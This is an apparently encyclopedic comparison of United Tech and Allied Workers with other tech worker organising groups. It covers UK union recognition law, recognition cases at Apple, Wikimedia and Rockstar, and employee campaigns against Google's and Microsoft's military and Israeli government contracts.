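# United Tech and Allied Workers compared with other tech worker organising groups

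## Five groups, and what kind of organisation each is

United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW) is the tech workers' branch of the Communication Workers Union (CWU), a British trade union best known for organising postal and telecoms staff. Its members include software engineers, content moderators and researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. The other four groups organise people in the same industry. The Tech Workers Coalition is an international network of volunteers. The Alphabet Workers Union is for North American staff and contractors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. IWGB Game Workers is a British union branch for people who make games. No Tech for Apartheid campaigns against Project Nimbus, the cloud computing contract that Google and Amazon hold with the Israeli government.

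Comparing the five groups can help show what employees of AI companies can make their employers do, and whether the form of their organisation matters. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, is optimistic, arguing that DeepMind's researchers have rare skills, that the company worries about losing them, and that new recruits would struggle to catch up with technology that changes while they train. Employees have leverage, in this sense, when they can change a company's decision by making the alternative damaging to it. Steinhorn's interviewees all support the union drive, so they have reason to rate their own position highly. Even if they are right, scarcity mostly strengthens each researcher's individual bargaining position. To use it for a shared demand, such as a say over military customers, they need some way of acting together.

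Workers usually organise through a trade union. The British government's guide *Joining a trade union* describes a union as an organisation, generally made up of workers or employees, that looks after its members' interests at work. It negotiates pay and conditions, discusses large redundancies with employers and goes with members to disciplinary meetings. A branch is a section of a union, often with its own name and officers, that works under the parent union's rules.

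A union normally needs recognition to negotiate for a whole workforce. Recognition means that the employer accepts, voluntarily or under a legal order, that the union bargains on behalf of a group of workers. This group, called the bargaining unit, includes everyone in the defined jobs, whether or not they have joined the union. People can still join a union that their employer does not recognise. IWGB Game Workers' *Frequently Asked Questions* promises help even to someone who is the only union member at a company. In the United States, a union that organises and campaigns without majority support or recognition is called a minority union, and the employer does not have to bargain with it.

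Networks and single-issue campaigns are looser than unions. A network connects people across many workplaces to share information and help each other organise, but it does not bargain for them. A single-issue campaign tries to win one decision, and people who don't work at the company can take part. Neither can call a strike in Britain because only a registered trade union can organise one, as IWGB Game Workers explain to recruits.

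| Group | Started | Form | Open to | Dues | Latest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTAW | September 2020 | National branch of the CWU | Tech workers of every kind in the UK, support staff, students | £4.84 to £17.03 a month | Over 2,000 (March 2023) |
| Tech Workers Coalition | 2014 | Volunteer network | Workers in and around tech, and supporters | None stated | Thousands on its Slack |
| Alphabet Workers Union | January 2021 | Minority union within the Communications Workers of America | Alphabet staff and contractors in the US and Canada | 1% of total pay | Over 1,000 |
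| IWGB Game Workers | December 2018 | Branch of the IWGB | UK games workers and students, except senior managers | £5 to £35 a month | Over 2,000 (after October 2025) |
| No Tech for Apartheid | October 2021 | Single-issue campaign | Supporters inside and outside the companies | None stated | No membership figure |

### UTAW

Members of the Tech Workers Coalition's London chapter are often credited with creating UTAW, and the sources support this. The Tech Workers Coalition dates the chapter to early 2019 and records that it closed about a year after its first public meeting, in favour of opening a branch in the CWU. The CWU's launch statement, *The Communication Workers’ Union Is a Tech Workers’ Union* (2020), also says that the coalition's British arm approached the union. John Chadfield, then UTAW's branch secretary and now a CWU national officer, told Kennedy in an interview for *Red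 Pepper* magazine that the plan came from a working group of the London chapter. Welcome to the Jungle's *Taking on tyrants* (2020) traces it to a couple of tech workers who met through the chapter in late 2019.

Chadfield recalled that the founders talked to several unions and chose the CWU after its general secretary, Dave Ward, joined the first call. The founders also pointed to the ties between American tech workers and the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a separate union with a similar name. The CWU's national executive agreed unanimously to set up the branch.

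UTAW is formally a branch of the CWU, although it describes itself as a union and journalists often call it one. It has the same structure as every other CWU branch and must follow the same rules, so when its members seek recognition from an employer, they seek it for the CWU. As a branch, this small group gets the legal advice and political weight of a large organisation, which says it has over 185,000 members. UTAW's members pay CWU dues, which the CWU's *We're on your side at work* lists as £4.84 to £17.03 a month, depending on employer and hours.

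UTAW, part of the CWU, is open to people who develop or deploy technology in any sector, people whose workplace belongs to a tech company, people whose labour a tech company depends on, and students who plan to work in tech. This includes cleaners, couriers and warehouse assistants as well as programmers.

*United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW)* (Ellis and Ward, 2021) told CWU branches on 1 February 2021 that UTAW had just reached its initial target of 200 members. By March 2023 it had more than 2,000, according to Left Foot Forward's *Membership to the tech union has nearly tripled*. UTAW said its membership had nearly tripled in the preceding six months, which would put it at roughly 700 in autumn 2022. Most of the growth therefore came during six months of mass layoffs at tech companies, which the union named as one of the causes.

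The March 2023 figure appears to be the latest public total. UTAW's *A union starts with you* claims that it represents more tech workers than anyone else, but gives no number. There are later signs of strength in particular workplaces. CWU's 2025 press release *Tiktok Moderator Redundancies "Union Busting" And "Putting Millions At Risk"* counted hundreds of TikTok's London moderation and safety staff as members, though it also announced that the company was cutting those teams. CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* mentions a drive among over 1,000 workers at DeepMind's London offices, but that figure is the size of the workforce the union hopes to bargain for, not the number who have joined.

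Any of these numbers is tiny compared with the whole industry. CWU's *United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW) National Branch* puts the British tech and digital sector at 2.93 million jobs, with fewer than 3% of workers in any union. Two thousand members would be less than 0.1% of the sector's workforce.

UTAW's aims range from ordinary casework to the much more ambitious goal of what it calls "worker control". Eran Cohen, then the branch's chair, defended the phrase in the *Red Pepper* interview. Cohen argued that big tech companies make so much money that even a large pay rise barely reduces their profits, and that high salaries for some staff serve to justify harsh treatment of others. When Kennedy asked what steps would lead to worker control, Cohen gave a reason for wanting it but no plan.

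Cohen was confident, however, that most tech workers could easily make industrial action effective because they are so hard to do without. Cohen cited a faulty network configuration that had recently taken Facebook offline for six hours. The outage shows how much depends on a few systems, but it was an accident, so it is little evidence of whether the people who run such systems would agree to stop work together. Some of UTAW's early supporters were less sure that their value would last. Duncan, a software support worker, told Welcome to the Jungle in 2020 that his good pay was due to a skills shortage that "could very soon change".

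Another, more modest case for the branch is that UTAW's founders were offering tech workers a way to protest together without resigning. The CWU cites a finding that 28% of British tech workers had seen decisions about technology that they thought could harm people or society, and that nearly a fifth of those workers left their company as a result.

### The Tech Workers Coalition

Much of UTAW's outlook comes from the American network behind the London chapter. *The Beginnings of TWC (excerpt from Against Tech Oligarchy)*, by long-standing members Tan and Redwine (2026), credits Rachel Melendes and Matt Schaefer with founding the network in 2014. Melendes worked for a contractor in a tech company's cafeteria and later became an organiser for Unite Here, a service workers' union. Schaefer was a software engineer. They insisted that "tech worker" should include cafeteria staff, content moderators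 and gig workers, and that a well-paid engineer was also a worker, with interests opposed to management's. UTAW's generous membership rule reflects the same idea.

The network spread from the San Francisco Bay Area to New York, Seattle, Boston and Washington, and abroad to Berlin and Bangalore. Its centre was a workspace on the messaging service Slack, which Tan and Redwine say drew thousands of people. That is the closest thing to a membership figure, but it is a loose one because people can have a Slack account without committing to anything. Tech Workers Coalition's *Worker power in the tech industry* defines membership as attending meetings, in person or online. All the organisers are volunteers.

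The Tech Workers Coalition says "we are not a union ourselves", but it offers to help people who want to unionise and directs them to existing efforts. Its stated aim is to build worker power through self-organisation and education, and many chapters have run training with the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union. The coalition can also connect colleagues who might not meet at work. Microsoft was so large and divided that Tan first met like-minded colleagues through the coalition's Slack, and could then bring them into an organising committee inside the company.

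The coalition played this part in London, where its members met through the local chapter, decided they needed a union, and closed the chapter once they had one.

### The Alphabet Workers Union

Google employees in the United States took a similar step a few months later. They began organising with the CWA, their parent union, in 2020 and announced the Alphabet Workers Union on 4 January 2021, when it represented just over 200 workers (Fortune, 2021). The union first belonged to the CWA's Local 1400 (a local is roughly the American equivalent of a branch). The Stand's *NLRB affirms Google’s obligation to bargain* (2026) gives it its own local number, 9009. The union's president is Parul Koul, a software engineer.

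The Alphabet Workers Union is open to anyone who works at Alphabet in the US or Canada, including interns, managers below director level and the "temps, vendors and contractors" who work for Google through other firms, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Dues are 1% of total annual pay. The union estimates that an engineer might pay $3,000 a year and a contractor $400 or less. It sends the CWA a flat $300 a year for each member, which is a tenth of the engineer's dues and at least three quarters of the contractor's, so in effect the engineers pay for most of the union's own staff and campaigns. By comparison, a UTAW member on the top rate pays about £204 a year.

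The union claims over a thousand members. KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026) puts Google's workforce at over 190,000, so the union has signed up about half of one per cent. The comparison is rough because the union also admits contractors and recruits in only two countries, but no plausible correction would bring it near a majority.

Reuters' *Google workers form small union, eyeing more protests over working conditions* explained at the launch that, under American law, Alphabet could ignore a minority union's demands until most employees supported it. The Alphabet Workers Union prefers the word "pre-majority", which implies that a majority will come, and it objects to the label "solidarity union" because it says it is already a real union. It has no fixed list of demands and describes its purpose as building a structure that can put force behind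 whatever demands workers make. Its launch issues included pay and the classification of employees.

It has no formal tie to UTAW, and Google's British staff cannot join it. It lists Google unions for colleagues abroad in Ireland, Japan, Korea, Poland and Switzerland, but none in Britain.

### No Tech for Apartheid

No Tech for Apartheid also began with Google employees, but it is a campaign rather than a union. In October 2021 more than 500 workers at Google and Amazon published an open letter in *The Guardian* calling on both companies to cancel Project Nimbus. The next day over 40 outside organisations, among them Jewish Voice for Peace, MPower Change and Fight for the Future, launched the campaign in support of the workers. Fight for the Future's *40+ Organizations Join 500+ Tech Workers* (2021) valued the contract at $1.22 billion and demanded that the companies end it and refuse any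 other contract that enables the oppression of Palestinians.

No Tech For Apartheid has published no membership rules or dues. The campaign presents itself as answering a call from over 1,000 Google and Amazon workers, a count of employees who object to the contract. Because it has no bargaining unit, it can draw on staff at both companies and on people who work at neither, but it has no standing to negotiate for them.

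UTAW is linked to this kind of activism by influence and shared aims. Chadfield told Welcome to the Jungle that most early members came to UTAW because single-issue groups had succeeded, and gave Amazon Employees for Climate Justice as an example. More recently, Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind staff in the CWU want to stop the Israeli military and the US Department of Defense from using Google's AI. The staff are pursuing this demand through their union, and part of it is close to No Tech for Apartheid's.

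### Game Workers, and UTAW's rivals and partners in Britain

IWGB Game Workers is older than UTAW and the most similar to it in form. It began as the British chapter of Game Workers Unite, an international movement, and in December 2018 became a branch of the Independent Workers' Union of Great Britain (IWGB), a small union that also organises delivery riders. Pottenger (2020) interviewed one of its founders, the game designer Declan Peach, in *Game Workers Unite!*. GamesIndustry.biz's *IWGB launches video game workers union branch* called the branch the second union in the world for the industry's employees.

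The IWGB Game Workers branch accepts direct employees, freelancers, agency and casual staff, students, and former games workers who intend to return. It generally excludes people with the power to hire and fire. Dues rise with salary, from £5 a month to £35 for those earning £80,000 or more. On its home page, in text written after October 2025, the branch claims over 2,000 members across more than 80 studios.

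The IWGB Game Workers' manifesto is far more specific than UTAW's talk of worker control. They want recognition, a four-day week without loss of pay, an end to reliance on overtime, annual pay rises that match inflation and better redundancy terms. They also want rules to keep AI from replacing workers or undermining the originality of games. They see AI chiefly as a threat to jobs and craft, whereas the DeepMind staff build AI and are worried about what customers do with it.

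In principle, the two branches compete directly. The CWU's launch statement listed game developers among the people joining UTAW, and a programmer at a British games studio qualifies for both. On a salary of £50,000, that programmer would pay £25 a month to the Game Workers and at most £17.03 to UTAW. The rivalry looks friendly, at least from UTAW's side, as Chadfield named the IWGB's work with games staff as an inspiration. The Game Workers' narrower field may be an advantage, because a union seeking recognition needs its members concentrated in particular workplaces, and their 2,000 members average about 25 to a studio.

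Prospect, another union, is the more immediate competitor for Google's British staff. *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (Kelly, 2026) reported in November that Google had agreed to let Prospect speak to its employees across the UK about joining.

Unite, one of Britain's largest unions, cooperates with UTAW, though it has its own London Digital & Tech branch and could easily have been a competitor too. Unite describes a discussion at the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, where activists from Prospect, Unite and UTAW appeared together. The cooperation goes further at DeepMind, where the TUC reports members of the CWU and Unite acting together. The two unions are asking for joint recognition there, which would let both bargain for the same group of staff without either having to win over the other's members first.

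## What British law gives a tech union

When a British employer will not recognise a union voluntarily, the union can ask the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that decides these disputes, to order recognition. Even before a union is recognised, employers may not dismiss people for joining it, and since October 2026 unions have had a right to seek access to workplaces to recruit.

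### The route to compulsory recognition

A bid for compulsory recognition can go through seven steps:

1. The union writes to the employer, names the group of workers it wants to bargain for and asks for recognition.
2. The employer has 10 working days to accept, refuse or offer talks.
3. If the employer offers talks, the two sides have 20 working days to reach a deal, or longer if both want it. They can ask Acas, the public conciliation service, to mediate.
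4. If the employer refuses or does not reply, or if the talks fail, the union can apply to the CAC.
5. The CAC checks that at least 10% of the workers in the proposed bargaining unit are union members.
6. If the two sides cannot agree on who belongs in the bargaining unit, the CAC decides. It has to consider above all whether the unit is compatible with effective management.
7. If most workers in the unit are already members, the CAC can order recognition without a vote. Otherwise it normally arranges a secret ballot, and orders recognition if the union wins.

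An order obliges the employer to bargain with the union, but not to agree to anything the union asks for.

The Employment Rights Act 2025 has made this route easier. An official notice, *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026), lists two changes that took effect on 6 April 2026. A union no longer has to show at the start that most workers in the unit would probably support recognition, which it used to do with petitions or similar evidence. To win a ballot, it now needs only a simple majority of the votes cast. Previously, the yes votes also had to come from at least 40% of everyone in the unit, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

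In a unit of 1,000 workers where 600 vote, the union now needs 301 yes votes, a simple majority. Before April 2026 it would have needed 400, two thirds of those voting. Under the old rule, many abstentions in effect counted as votes against the union. If fewer than 400 people voted, the union could not win even if all of them voted yes. The rule made no difference once turnout reached 80%, because a majority of 800 votes is already more than 400.

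The Act also lets the government lower the 10% membership test to as little as 2%, a change that the law firm Stone King's *Trade unions* lists among the key reforms. The government has to consult first, and Osborne Clarke notes that the 10% test stays until new regulations replace it. In a unit of 1,000, the union still needs 100 members to meet the test, but it might eventually need only 20.

### Apple's Cambridge shop

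The CWU's bid for recognition at Apple's shop in Cambridge shows how slow the procedure can be. The union applied on 15 May 2025 and the CAC accepted the application on 6 June. The two sides could not agree on the bargaining unit. The union wanted it to cover permanent staff below manager level, and the CAC panel decided to include flexible workers as well. The CAC's documents give both 26 June and 15 August as the date of that decision. Most workers in the unit were not union members, so in September the panel gave notice of a ballot. The union and Apple then argued until January 2026 about the union's access to staff.

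All 88 staff voted in March 2026, rejecting recognition by 71 votes to 17, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026). The CAC held back the result until 19 May while it considered a complaint from the union, and closed the case on 1 June, more than a year after the application.

The 40% rule still applied, but it didn't affect the result because the union lost heavily on a full turnout. To accept the application under the old test of likely support, the CAC must have thought that most workers in the proposed unit would probably favour recognition, yet nine months later only 19% voted for it. Support may have fallen during the delay, or the early evidence may have overstated it. The flexible workers whom the panel added may also have been less keen.

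On 10 March, before anyone knew the result of the vote, the union complained about Apple's conduct. Such a complaint succeeds only if the employer used an unfair practice, such as undue influence on voters, and this changed, or was likely to change, whether or how someone voted. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Unfair Practice Decision* (2026) rejected all four of the union's complaints.

The union alleged that a manager had sent a known opponent of the union to help a colleague with the ballot. The manager denied it, and the union produced no direct evidence. The union also said that Apple had held compulsory, intimidating meetings on the first two days of voting. Apple agreed that it had held two meetings of about half an hour. The panel accepted that the content of the meetings might be partisan, but found that attendance was voluntary and that Apple had followed the official code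 of practice.

The complaint about pay troubled the panel more. Four days before voting began, Apple announced a pay rise for about 4,400 staff in 39 shops, and said the rise might come later in shops with a collective bargaining agreement. The panel questioned why Apple needed to tell everyone this when it concerned only one shop. But it accepted Apple's explanation that the rise was a national response to a higher minimum wage, and pointed out that Apple had written that the rise might be delayed, not withdrawn.

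The union's last complaint was that Apple had called union meetings in working hours too disruptive and then held its own. The panel accepted Apple's evidence of disruption and noted that the two sides had agreed most of the access arrangements. It also said it understood why the union had complained.

The decision leaves employers a lot of room to campaign against a union while their staff are voting. But a stricter ruling might not have saved this bid, because at least 28 of the 71 opponents would have had to vote the other way.

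UTAW's role in the case is unclear. Both decisions list the CWU as the applicant and neither mentions UTAW, but that would be true even if the branch had run the whole campaign. UTAW's membership rules do cover shop staff at tech companies.

### Wikimedia in Britain and the United States

British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the American non-profit that operates Wikipedia, asked for union recognition on 24 June 2026. UTAW's *Wikipedia Workers in Britain set global first by seeking union recognition* (2026) said that a substantial majority of them were already members. The foundation employs these staff through another company, Safeguard, so UTAW has had to negotiate with Safeguard.

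At first the case closely followed the legal timetable. Safeguard offered talks on 7 July, within the 10 working days allowed. The two sides met with an Acas mediator on 31 July. UTAW applied to the CAC on 6 August, once the 20 working days had run out, and passed the membership test two weeks later.

The dispute is about who belongs in the bargaining unit. On 18 August Safeguard proposed leaving out all managers, lawyers and human resources staff, arguing that they would have a conflict of interest in bargaining. The staff's campaign group wants everyone included. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) argues that managers will work under the conditions the union negotiates and so should have a say in them. It adds that a single unit would be compatible with effective management and would avoid splitting the workforce into small groups, both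 of which the CAC has to consider. The CWU does not always seek to include managers, and asked to leave them out at Apple.

Each side blames the other for the breakdown of the talks. Safeguard told staff that the CWU preferred to stop them, while Wiki Workers United says the company asked for only two meetings and used both to try to shrink the unit. The CAC scheduled a hearing for 29 October and expected to rule by 20 November. Neither side appears to have announced a decision by early December. The ruling could settle most of the case, because a union may not need a ballot if most workers in the unit are members.

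The foundation's American staff started later but finished sooner. The CWA says a large majority of them signed cards in July authorising it to represent them. On 27 July the foundation declined to recognise the union voluntarily, so the union turned to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that runs union elections. By 4 September the union had won the vote by 158 to 14, with 213 workers eligible, according to Wiki Workers United (2026).

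The foundation may have refused because it wanted a vote first, rather than out of hostility to a union. Three days before the refusal, its chief executive, Bernadette Meehan, had promised that "if the decision is to have a union, we'll have a union", according to Wiki Workers United's *[union needed]* (2026).

The American procedure has fewer steps. A union can ask the NLRB for an election, without a period of talks first, once 30% of the workers in the unit have shown interest, usually by signing cards. Workers can sign a card without joining the union, whereas the British test counts members. A simple majority of votes cast wins, as it has in Britain only since April 2026.

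American law also gives supervisors and managers no right to unionise. The two sides can argue about who counts as a manager, but not about whether managers belong in the unit, the question that has delayed the British case. So the difference in speed comes partly from the law and partly from the British staff's decision to fight for a wider unit. The British system has one advantage for a union as strong as UTAW says it is at Wikimedia, because in the United States an employer that doubts the signed union cards can usually insist on an election.

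### Access to the workplace

Apple's legal duty to let the union speak to staff began only after the CAC had appointed someone to run the ballot. Since 30 October 2026, unions have been able to seek access much earlier, while they are still recruiting. Stone King explains that they can use this access to meet and organise workers, but not to organise industrial action. Requests follow a formal process, and the union can go to the CAC if it and the employer cannot agree. Employers that keep refusing risk fines of up to £500,000, according to Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*.

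In September, before the new right took effect, Prospect, UTAW's rival for Google's British staff, signed an access deal with Meta covering about 5,000 people. A deal with Google, which has more than 7,000 staff in Britain, followed on 2 November. Prospect can now contact Google's staff in person and online, and run sessions at the company's offices, including its London headquarters in King's Cross, about joining a union.

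Google remains unenthusiastic about unions. It told Kelly that it made the agreement "to comply with the new UK workplace legislation" and wanted to preserve its "direct dialogue" with employees. The maximum fine would be trivial for a company of Google's size, so it probably cared more about being seen to obey the law than about the money.

Prospect still has to persuade people to join. If it sought recognition for all of Google's British staff, it would need more than 700 members just to meet the 10% test. Prospect hopes recognition would bring a say over pay, flexible working and how the company introduces AI at work.

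Prospect's deal with Google means competition for UTAW, but it is not a recognition agreement, so it does not close Google to other unions. The CWU can use the same right of access. The TUC also says that, under the new Act, employers can no longer use one union to block another's recognition.

### Protection from dismissal

Even where an employer does not recognise a union, it may not legally dismiss people for belonging to the union or for taking part in its activities outside working hours. The dispute between IWGB Game Workers and Rockstar Games, which makes the *Grand Theft Auto* series, tests how well this protection works in practice.

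Rockstar dismissed 34 people in Britain and Canada on 30 October 2025, according to Gamereactor's *While the judge deliberates, 1,600 Rockstar staff are voting on a union* (2026). The union says 31 of its members lost their jobs.

Rockstar says it dismissed the staff for gross misconduct because they discussed confidential information, including features of unannounced games, on the chat platform Discord. Video Games Chronicle's *Judge denies request from fired Rockstar employees to be paid* quotes the company as saying that the channel was open to competitors' employees, a games journalist and dozens of anonymous people. The union says staff used the server to discuss unionising. The BBC's *Grand Theft Auto studio accused of 'union busting' after sacking workers* quotes the union as calling the dismissals "the most blatant and ruthless act of union busting" in the industry's history.

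Both accounts could be partly true. People can discuss a union and a confidential project in the same channel, and the tribunal has to decide which discussion was the real reason for the dismissals.

Twenty-nine of the former Rockstar employees asked for interim relief, which would have put them back on the payroll until the case ended. In January 2026 Judge Frances Eccles refused because they did not appear likely to win at a full hearing, as Rockstar's lawyers, Lewis Silkin (2026), reported. Hitmarker's *Fired Rockstar staff will not receive pay until legal case is over* describes two of the judge's reasons: Rockstar had also dismissed people who were not in the union, and had kept some who supported it.

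The union did better in June, when a tribunal refused to throw out its blacklisting claims. Blacklisting means compiling information about people involved in union activity in order to discriminate against them. The ruling only allowed the claims to go to trial, though IWGB Game Workers' *Rockstar suffers legal setback as judge rules against studio in union-busting dispute* (2026) presented it as a major blow to the company.

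While the case continued, the union also asked Rockstar for voluntary recognition. The games studio ZA/UM had set a precedent in October 2025, when it became the first in Britain with a recognised union, according to IWGB Game Workers' *Rockstar Games workers launch bid for IWGB Union recognition*. After four months of talks, Rockstar's British staff below director level voted on a deal that would have let the union negotiate over pay, overtime, bonuses, leave and pensions, and required the company to consult staff about its use of AI. Jennifer Kolbe, Rockstar's head of publishing, had said that if the staff wanted a union, they would have one.

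When voting closed on 26 November 2026, 75.3% of the Rockstar UK staff who voted had opposed union recognition, on a turnout of 93.2%. GeekRadar's *Rockstar’s UK staff vote against union recognition on 93.2% turnout* (2026) reports 1,544 voters, which means roughly 1,160 voted against and 380 in favour. Kolbe told Bloomberg that the result showed strong support for "direct relationships" between staff and management, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). The union acknowledged that it had more to do to earn colleagues' trust.

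The dismissals may have frightened some people away from the union, although its president had insisted in the summer that it was "stronger than ever". But fear would have to have changed a great many votes to explain a margin of three to one. The result is also a reason not to expect too much from the new law. The law firm Womble Bond Dickinson's *Simplification of the trade union recognition process* predicts that the reforms "will shift the dial in favour of recognition". They should help unions that have more supporters than opponents but struggle with turnout. But at both Apple and Rockstar, turnout was very high and most people voted no.

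The vote does not affect whether the dismissals were lawful. The tribunal in Glasgow began its full hearing in September and finished on 18 November, the day before *Grand Theft Auto VI* came out. By then 23 former employees were bringing the claim. Judge Lucy Wiseman promised to work as quickly as possible but gave no date for a judgment. The case was still undecided when the recognition ballot closed.

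The former employees have therefore waited more than a year to learn whether the law protected them. Even if they win, they might not get their jobs back, because an employer can refuse a tribunal's order to reinstate someone and pay extra compensation instead. The judgment is particularly relevant to staff at AI companies, who also handle confidential work and may mention it in the channels where they organise.

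## Pressure on employers without union recognition

A group without recognition can make an employer's decision embarrassing or expensive, though it cannot make the employer negotiate. Employees sign petitions, walk out, talk to journalists and resign, and sometimes they use their rights as shareholders. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, the group Chadfield named as an inspiration for UTAW's early members, tried several of these in 2019. Members who held Amazon stock proposed a shareholder resolution calling for a climate plan. It failed, but that September, the day before a planned walkout, Amazon promised to reach net zero carbon emissions by 2040. Google's staff have less to gain from shareholder resolutions because Alphabet's two founders control just over half the votes.

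Employees in the United States can also file legal charges. The law protects employees who act together over pay or conditions, whether or not they have a union, and the NLRB can order an employer to reinstate someone it has punished for this. The protection is less certain when employees object to what a customer does with their work, as they have in the best-known campaigns at Google and Microsoft.

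### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven, a programme that used machine learning to help with military intelligence and drone strikes. Many Google employees learned from the press in 2018 that their company was working on it. Thousands objected, including senior engineers, and some resigned, according to In These Times' *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*. Their open letter asked Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

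In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. It then published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The employees had asked for more than this. Google completed the existing contract and said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

It helped the protesters that Google could drop the contract without breaking it and that engineers were scarce. JS Tan, who wrote a history of the movement with Clarissa Redwine, recalls in Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) that companies then often lived up to their employees' progressive values because unhappy staff could easily find another job.

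The pledge lasted until 4 February 2025, when Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its principles. DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and a colleague argued at the time that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. The pledge was only company policy, so Google could withdraw it without its employees' consent.

*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that in late April 2026 Google signed a contract letting the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", including mission planning and weapons targeting. More than 600 employees had petitioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, against the deal. The protest was much smaller than the one in 2018 and did not stop the contract.

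### Project Nimbus

No Tech for Apartheid has been asking Google and Amazon to cancel Project Nimbus since 2021. This demand is harder to meet than the one over Maven. The contract runs for seven years, according to KQED, and Breese reports that its terms bar the companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular parts of the Israeli government. Google would therefore have to break the contract to meet the demand, or even to cut off only the military.

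Google says that Nimbus is "not directed at" sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. But the contract covers Israel's defence ministry and its security agency, according to *Google and Amazon* (2026) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Breese adds that training materials leaked in 2022 showed the ministry could use Google's tools for face detection and object tracking. Google's statement could still be literally true, since an army can find a general-purpose service useful even if it wasn't designed for military use.

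On 16 April 2024 employees held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Police arrested nine of them, and Google then fired all nine, HR Dive reported. The company dismissed 28 people in the first round and more the following week, and the campaign put the total at about 50. Google said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disrupting its offices, while the campaign said some had only been bystanders.

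Dozens of the workers took their case to the NLRB at the end of April. They argued that their protest was peaceful and "directly and explicitly connected to their terms and conditions of work", according to CNN (2024). They asked for their jobs back, lost pay, and a promise that Google would not retaliate against lawful protest. To win, they probably have to show that objecting to a customer counts as objecting to working conditions, and that they did not lose the law's protection by occupying an office. The NLRB's docket for *Google, LLC* (2024), a charge that matches theirs in date, city and allegation, was still open in May 2026 and listed no ruling.

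The campaign has not changed the contract either. In April 2026 EFF complained that Amazon and Google had refused to act on its concerns about Nimbus. It said Amazon had ignored its letters and Google had repeatedly promised a reply without giving a meaningful one. If the contract runs for seven years from 2021, Google's next chance to leave without breaking it will be in 2028.

The campaign's arguments still persuade people inside Google. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, returned from maternity leave in August 2025 and urged her team to discuss Nimbus, but a senior manager refused to put it on a meeting agenda. Liguori told Breese that when she posted news articles in internal channels, the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" for breaking its rules on aggressive language. She resigned on 20 October 2026 and criticised Google publicly, despite a lifetime agreement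 not to disparage the company. In early November a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce such agreements against former employees who criticise it. The concession does not affect Nimbus, but it makes it safer for employees who resign to explain their reasons publicly.

### Microsoft and No Azure for Apartheid

Microsoft has partly done what Google's protesters want. On 25 September 2025 it announced that it had stopped providing certain cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Seven weeks earlier *The Guardian*, with the Israeli-Palestinian outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, had reported that the military surveillance agency Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

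The employees' group No Azure for Apartheid had by then been campaigning for more than a year for Microsoft to end all its work with the Israeli military. Hossam Nasr, who helped start the group, organised a vigil on the company's campus in October 2024. He told In These Times that Microsoft dismissed him by phone the next day. The company dismissed more employees in 2025, after some disrupted its fiftieth-anniversary event and others occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. In May 2025 Microsoft said its reviews had found no evidence that the military had used Microsoft technology to harm people in Gaza.

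The press investigation was probably the immediate cause of the change. The protests had not changed the company's position before August, but it ordered a new review within days of the report. Smith also thanked *The Guardian*, explaining that its sources had information Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments to customers.

Employees may still have contributed. The occupation of Smith's office came after the report and kept attention on the company. The journalists had also relied on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company, who were not necessarily members of the group.

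The decision fell well short of the group's demand because Microsoft kept its other Israeli government work, including cybersecurity. Microsoft was able to cut off one unit by enforcing its standard terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance. If Breese is right about the terms of Nimbus, Google agreed to give up that option.

### The Alphabet Workers Union

The Alphabet Workers Union chose at its launch not to seek NLRB recognition so that it could include both Google's direct employees and its contractors (Lodewick, 2022, *Push to unionize tech workers gets more momentum*). A bargaining unit has to be tied to a particular employer, and the contractors legally work for other firms.

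The Alphabet Workers Union can file charges on its members' behalf even though it is a minority union. Its first settlement came about three months after its launch, when Shannon Wait, a suspended data centre technician in South Carolina, got her job back. Her employer, the contractor Modis, also had to accept that staff could join a union and discuss their wages, according to Capacity Media. In December 2021, the union filed a charge for Tuesday Carne, a data centre worker who lost her job after asking about holiday pay. The Alphabet Workers Union (2023) announced a settlement in July 2023 that included back pay and front pay, which is compensation for future earnings. Both cases were about pay or union membership, where the law is much clearer than it is on military customers.

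Even a settlement may not deter a rich company. In 2022, Google settled on undisclosed terms with four engineers who said it had fired them for organising. One of them, Kathryn Spiers, said there was "no real recourse" because Google could fire anyone if it was willing to fight in court (Masmoudi, 2022).

#### Bargaining for contractors

Although the union as a whole has no recognition, small groups of contractors within it have won the right to bargain. The first were shop workers for Google Fiber, the company's broadband service, in Kansas City, who voted 9 to 1 to join in March 2022. Their petition to the NLRB named only their direct employer, BDS Connected Solutions, which avoided a dispute with Google but also left Google out of the negotiations. Google said the matter was between the workers and BDS.

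A group of YouTube Music workers in Austin, Texas, employed by the contractor Cognizant, argued that Google also had to bargain with them because it was their joint employer, meaning that it shared control over their working conditions. A National Labor Relations Board official agreed in March 2023, and the workers voted 41 to 0 for the union the following month. The board found that Google directly controlled their supervision, benefits and hours.

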